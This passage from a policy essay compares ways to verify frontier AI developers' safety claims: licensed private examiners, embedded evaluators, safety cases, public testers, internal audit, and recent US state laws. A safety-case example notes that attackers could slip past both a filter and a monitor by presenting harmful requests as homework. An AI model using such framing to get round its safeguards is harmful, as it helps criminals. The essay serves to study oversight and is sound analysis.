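The licensed private examiners, client fees and public oversight come from finance, but the outcome standards and legal protection do not. According to Scholl, Hadfield and Clark would let the private regulator impose meaningful penalties on a client and still keep it, whereas Fathom's proposal has no such penalties, so an organisation that wanted to punish a client would have to give up that client's fee.

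In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, Dean Ball, one of Brundage's co-authors, argues for private examiners. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to publish safety plans, but neither law provides a way to check proactively that developers follow their plans. Ball compares this to a law that made Walmart publish its income without an audit. He also doubts that officials could write good safety standards now. His argument therefore supports outside verification but counts against the first step of the Hadfield-Clark design, in which the government defines the outcomes.

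Ball adds that auditing is cheap, with fees averaging less than 0.10% of a public company's revenue. The figure is rough because it comes from an AI model's analysis of SEC data and some web searches. For a developer with revenue of $500 million, 0.10% is $500,000, which is within the estimated cost of a level 1 audit. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, a level 3 audit at $5 million a year would cost 0.025% of revenue. The largest developers could therefore afford deeper audits, and the obstacles are mainly limits in technology and access and a shortage of skilled people.

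Scholl's objection is about incentives. Before the 2008 crash, banks paid government-approved credit-rating agencies to rate packages of loans. If an agency's employee thought a package didn't deserve the top rating, the bank could take it to a more lenient agency. Strict agencies would have lost business immediately, while the penalties for lenient ones came years later and never threatened their survival.

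A verification organisation might behave the same way. In a hypothetical case, a client pays it $1 million a year, or $10 million over a decade, and keeping that client carries a 5% risk of losing a licence worth $50 million. The expected loss is only $2.5 million. Scholl also points out that people who buy a building want strict fire codes because they don't want it to burn down. But AI buyers may prefer a lightly checked model with more features, because much of the possible harm would fall on other people.

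The obvious remedy is to assign organisations to developers at random, as in the Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors. Scholl objects that this would destroy the competition that is supposed to produce better tests. He may be overstating the problem, because organisations could compete to find faults rather than to win clients. A regulator could plant known faults in test models and assign more work to the organisations that found the most. But the regulator would then need considerable expertise of its own.

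### Evaluators who work inside the company

An embedded evaluator works at a developer for weeks or months. In the strongest version, the evaluator can watch training runs, read internal discussions and question any employee. OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 allow much less. According to Jefferson Public Radio, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September calling for several groups to have the same access as a company's own safety staff. They also wanted evaluators to keep full editorial control.

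Bank supervision resembles embedded AI evaluation more closely than financial auditing does. US regulators have long stationed examiners at the largest banks, where they follow the business all year rather than only after the books close. A bank can't legally refuse them its records, and regulators can order it to stop a dangerous practice. Embedded AI evaluators have neither power, because they work under contracts. However, they may be allowed to publish some of their findings, which benefits the public, while bank examiners' findings usually stay secret.

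Evaluators who work on site can notice changes more easily than outsiders. An evaluator who attends engineering meetings may hear that the company plans to route requests to another model, while an outsider would have to detect the switch from the answers. Working on site also helps evaluators learn which records exist and how the company's own staff get the best results from a model.

The main worry is that evaluators who work alongside a company's staff will come to share their views, or hope to be hired by the company. US law makes senior bank examiners wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. AI evaluators could follow the same rule and regularly move between the companies they evaluate.

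Close contact is also useless if nobody acts on what the examiners find. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve's review concluded that its supervisors had identified problems but hadn't made the bank fix them quickly enough. Those supervisors had legal powers, whereas an embedded AI evaluator whose warning is ignored can only leave or, if the contract allows, publish the warning.

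### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from safety-critical industries. The developer writes the argument and attaches the evidence, and a reviewer looks for false claims and missing steps.

Suppose a developer wants to release a programming assistant and argues that criminals will get little help from it. Its filter blocks 95% of harmful requests, and its monitoring catches 90% of those that pass the filter. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, 50 pass the filter and 5 of those escape the monitoring. The developer adds that its security is good enough to stop a thief from copying the model and running it without either safeguard.

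An auditor can test both percentages, but the argument also assumes that the filter and the monitoring fail independently. If criminals can fool both by presenting an attack as homework, all 50 requests could get through. The claim about theft matters even more, because neither percentage applies to a stolen copy. An ordinary test report could include both percentages and leave out both assumptions.

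Management's assertions in a financial audit are similar to a safety case, but a safety case also has to explain how its separate claims support the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify most or all of a company's safety cases at level 2 and every material part at level 3. They also call for research on a safety case for the whole organisation, which would include its internal models, computing and management.

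A developer that has already decided to release a model may write a persuasive case and leave out awkward facts. This has happened in aviation. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer had written a safety case for the aircraft and an independent adviser had reviewed it, but it missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

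An auditor can guard against this by writing the strongest argument that the system is dangerous and asking the developer to answer it. The developer can also help by stating beforehand what evidence would be enough. In August 2026, OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered "more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. A published safety case could have specified the evidence OpenAI needed before resuming, and an outside reviewer could have checked whether OpenAI had it.

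### Government testers and private auditors

Some tests may be too sensitive for a private firm. A tester checking whether a model helps with a nuclear weapon, for example, has to know what useful help would look like. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) proposes that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical model tests, especially those that require access to the model's internal workings. Private firms would audit companies' governance and security, and could run tests that need only ordinary access, under public oversight.

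The proposal is based on nine existing systems of inspection, including those for aircraft, radio devices, medical software and companies' annual reports. Stein and colleagues divide each audit into three tasks: designing it, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence. In US aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For radio device security, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies judge only the auditors.

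Across the nine cases, public bodies did more of the oversight where outsiders could suffer serious harm, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and checking was expensive. They also did more in industries dominated by a few companies. All these conditions apply to frontier AI, so governments that followed the usual pattern would do much of the testing themselves.

The study shows what governments usually do, but Stein and colleagues didn't measure how effective the nine systems were. They assumed that a system works well when its auditors suit the industry. Some of their measures were also crude. They judged how uncertain an industry's risks were partly by the length of its international standards, and public concern by the number of Google News results.

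A government agency may also struggle to hire enough experts. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the United States could need hundreds of employees, and suggest funding the work partly through fees on the industry. Private firms could still do much of the work that requires less secrecy.

Brundage and colleagues prefer a mostly private system because governments may lack the skill and speed to do everything. But they think level 4 would probably require government involvement, because auditors would need legal authority and access to national security information. The two groups agree more than their papers' titles suggest, and differ mainly on how soon governments should do the testing themselves.

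Public testers solve the problem of a developer choosing and paying its examiner, but they can come under political pressure. Scholl raises this problem with Freedman's hope of separating facts from politics, writing that vaccines are still a political issue even though they are safe.

### Internal audit

Outside examiners see a company for a limited time, whereas internal auditors can keep watching. They examine the company's controls and report directly to its board, so the managers they examine don't decide what the board hears. Banks and listed companies commonly have internal auditors. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) work out how AI developers could have them too.

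One proposed design divides auditing into three layers. Auditors of the model would check whether its filters block harmful requests and whether tests of its abilities are valid. Auditors of the surrounding systems would check who can reach unreleased models and whether staff notice incidents. Auditors of governance would check who may approve a release and who can overrule a failed test.

| What internal auditors examine | How quickly findings go out of date | Cost | Disruption to releases |
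|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Quickly | High | High |
| Surrounding systems | Moderately | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Slowly | Low | Low |

These ratings are judgements, and the study didn't test them at a company. They show why a developer might favour audits of governance, which are cheap, durable and unlikely to delay a release. But Gomez and colleagues say that examining the model gives the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities. A board that wanted the most assurance for its money could therefore choose governance audits and learn little about its models.

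Gomez and colleagues favour a team with an in-house chief auditor and outside specialists. The chief auditor could read the most sensitive files, while the specialists would work in a secure room and see only what they needed. The team would examine different subjects at different intervals.

The company still employs the chief auditor, and a powerful founder may dominate the board that receives the reports. An outside firm would be more independent, but using one would put more secrets at risk. For these reasons, internal audit serves the board better than the public, who may never see the results. It can still help an outside auditor, who could repeat a sample of the internal team's checks and spend the time saved on areas the team had neglected.

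### What lawmakers and companies have adopted

Illinois has gone furthest, with a law (SB 315) that requires yearly independent audits from 2028. It passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The law firm Skadden summarizes the terms in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law covers developers with yearly revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10^26 calculations to train. The auditor must know about frontier model safety and must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, explaining each deviation. The developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report and send the report to the state.

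The summaries disagree about how much the audit covers. Levi and colleagues write that it covers the developer's obligations under the Act and its internal controls for meeting them. Another law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, mentions only the Act's requirements for a safety framework. If the audit covers only those requirements, an auditor might not have to check whether a developer reported serious incidents within 72 hours, as the Act requires.

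On either reading, the developer sets much of the standard it is audited against. It has to publish a framework with its own thresholds for dangerous abilities, and the auditor checks whether it followed that framework, so a developer with lax thresholds could still get a clean report. The law also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which do not yet exist for frontier AI.

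The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer that skips an audit can be fined up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A level 2 audit might itself cost about $1 million. A company with yearly revenue of $20 billion takes in $3 million in under 90 minutes. Bad publicity may therefore be a stronger reason to comply.

California adopted the name "independent verification organisation" but little of the original design. Under SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating these organisations. Applicants propose their own metrics and methods. Developers may pay the organisations at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. No developer has to hire one, and a court may consider an audit as evidence without treating it as conclusive. The law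 therefore lacks the government outcome standards and firm legal protection of the design that Scholl criticises. Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary and flexible and says it takes effect on 1 January.

The subject of the audits also changed as the bill went through the legislature. In an earlier version, described in a California State Assembly analysis, a "covered audit" could assess a model against an advanced safety standard. The final law defines it as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The change moved the audits away from finding out what a model can do and towards the work accountants already do.

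A companion law, AB 1405, creates the registry of AI auditors. According to the summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 nobody may sell or carry out a covered audit without registering. Members of the public will be able to report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the registry. The final law forbids auditors from seeking a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version would have made them wait 12 months after the audit, as senior bank examiners must. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the independence rules, since the state's accountancy board already regulates them.

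The EU's Code of Practice combines internal assurance with outside evaluation, though developers can sometimes be excused from the outside evaluation. According to Gomez and colleagues, a company can use its own staff or an outside firm for the internal assurance, but the results must go to the board or an equivalent body. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is less strict because outside audits under it are voluntary.

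Legislators elsewhere have considered stronger rules. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits of large frontier developers (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The July 2026 text covers models designed for "generality of output", so developers couldn't avoid it by leaving a model's purpose vague (U.S. House of Representatives, *Frontier Act*, 2026). Jefferson Public Radio reports that Representative Ted Lieu called for a committee vote on the bill in September. A bill in the New York State Senate would require a yearly outside report on whether developers follow their own safety frameworks. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national rules based on what models can do, and promised to support state laws until Congress acts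 (*The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026).

The expert reports due in Virginia and California in November 2026 could affect what states do next. California's was to advise on audit standards and on whether the most advanced developers should have to accept embedded evaluators.

Supporters of outside evaluation disagree about making it compulsory. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that strong legal requirements can prevent companies from testing for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that companies are more likely to do the minimum when they are only trying to satisfy a law. Both could be right about different companies. A law matters most for a developer that would otherwise refuse an audit, but it can't make a willing developer more candid and may make it less candid.

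### The designs against six difficulties

The table compares each design with ordinary voluntary evaluation, in which the developer chooses the evaluator and decides what access to give. Each mark shows whether the full design, as proposed, would reduce a difficulty, leave it unchanged or make it worse. The marks are judgements, since nobody has tested the designs side by side.

| Design | Records | Criteria | Scope | Skill | Change | Independence |
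|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance levels 1 and 2 | **Reduces:** level 2 opens some training logs and decision records | **Leaves:** the levels grade confidence, not safety | **Reduces:** level 2 looks beyond a single model | **Leaves:** level 1 misses abilities that are hard to elicit | **Reduces:** level 2 checks that customers get the tested model | **Reduces:** level 2 requires auditors to have several sources of income |
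| Assurance levels 3 and 4 (not yet feasible) | **Reduces:** computing records can expose secret training | **Leaves:** full access doesn't define "safe enough" | **Reduces:** the whole company is open to examination | **Reduces:** auditors can use more methods, though never all of them | **Reduces:** monitoring is continuous | **Reduces:** at level 3, the money can't come from the company |
| Licensed verification organisations | **Leaves:** a licence creates no new records | **Reduces:** the government defines the outcomes | **Leaves:** someone still has to choose which outcomes matter | **Leaves:** clients can avoid the most thorough testers | **Leaves:** each new model needs another test | **Worsens:** a lenient certificate also brings legal protection |
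| Embedded evaluators | **Reduces:** they learn which records exist | **Leaves:** they see more but have no agreed limit to apply | **Reduces:** they can see models used only inside the company | **Reduces:** they can learn from the company's own experts | **Reduces:** they may hear of changes in advance | **Worsens:** they need the company's consent and work beside its staff |
| Reviewed safety cases | **Reduces:** each claim needs evidence | **Reduces:** the developer must state and defend a limit | **Reduces:** the argument applies to a stated use | **Leaves:** failed tests still can't prove that an ability is absent | **Reduces:** reviewers can see which claims a change affects | **Leaves:** the developer still writes the argument |
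| Public tests with private audits | **Reduces:** a law can give public testers access | **Reduces:** a public body has the authority to set limits | **Leaves:** tests for severe risks miss ordinary errors | **Reduces:** public testers can use secret expertise, if they can hire enough people | **Leaves:** new models still need new tests | **Reduces:** the developer doesn't choose who runs the most sensitive tests |
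| Internal audit | **Reduces:** auditors have lasting access to company files | **Leaves:** company policy may remain the yardstick | **Reduces:** it can cover models, systems and management | **Leaves:** the same experts are scarce inside companies | **Reduces:** auditors can act between outside visits | **Worsens:** if it replaces an outside audit, the company examines itself |
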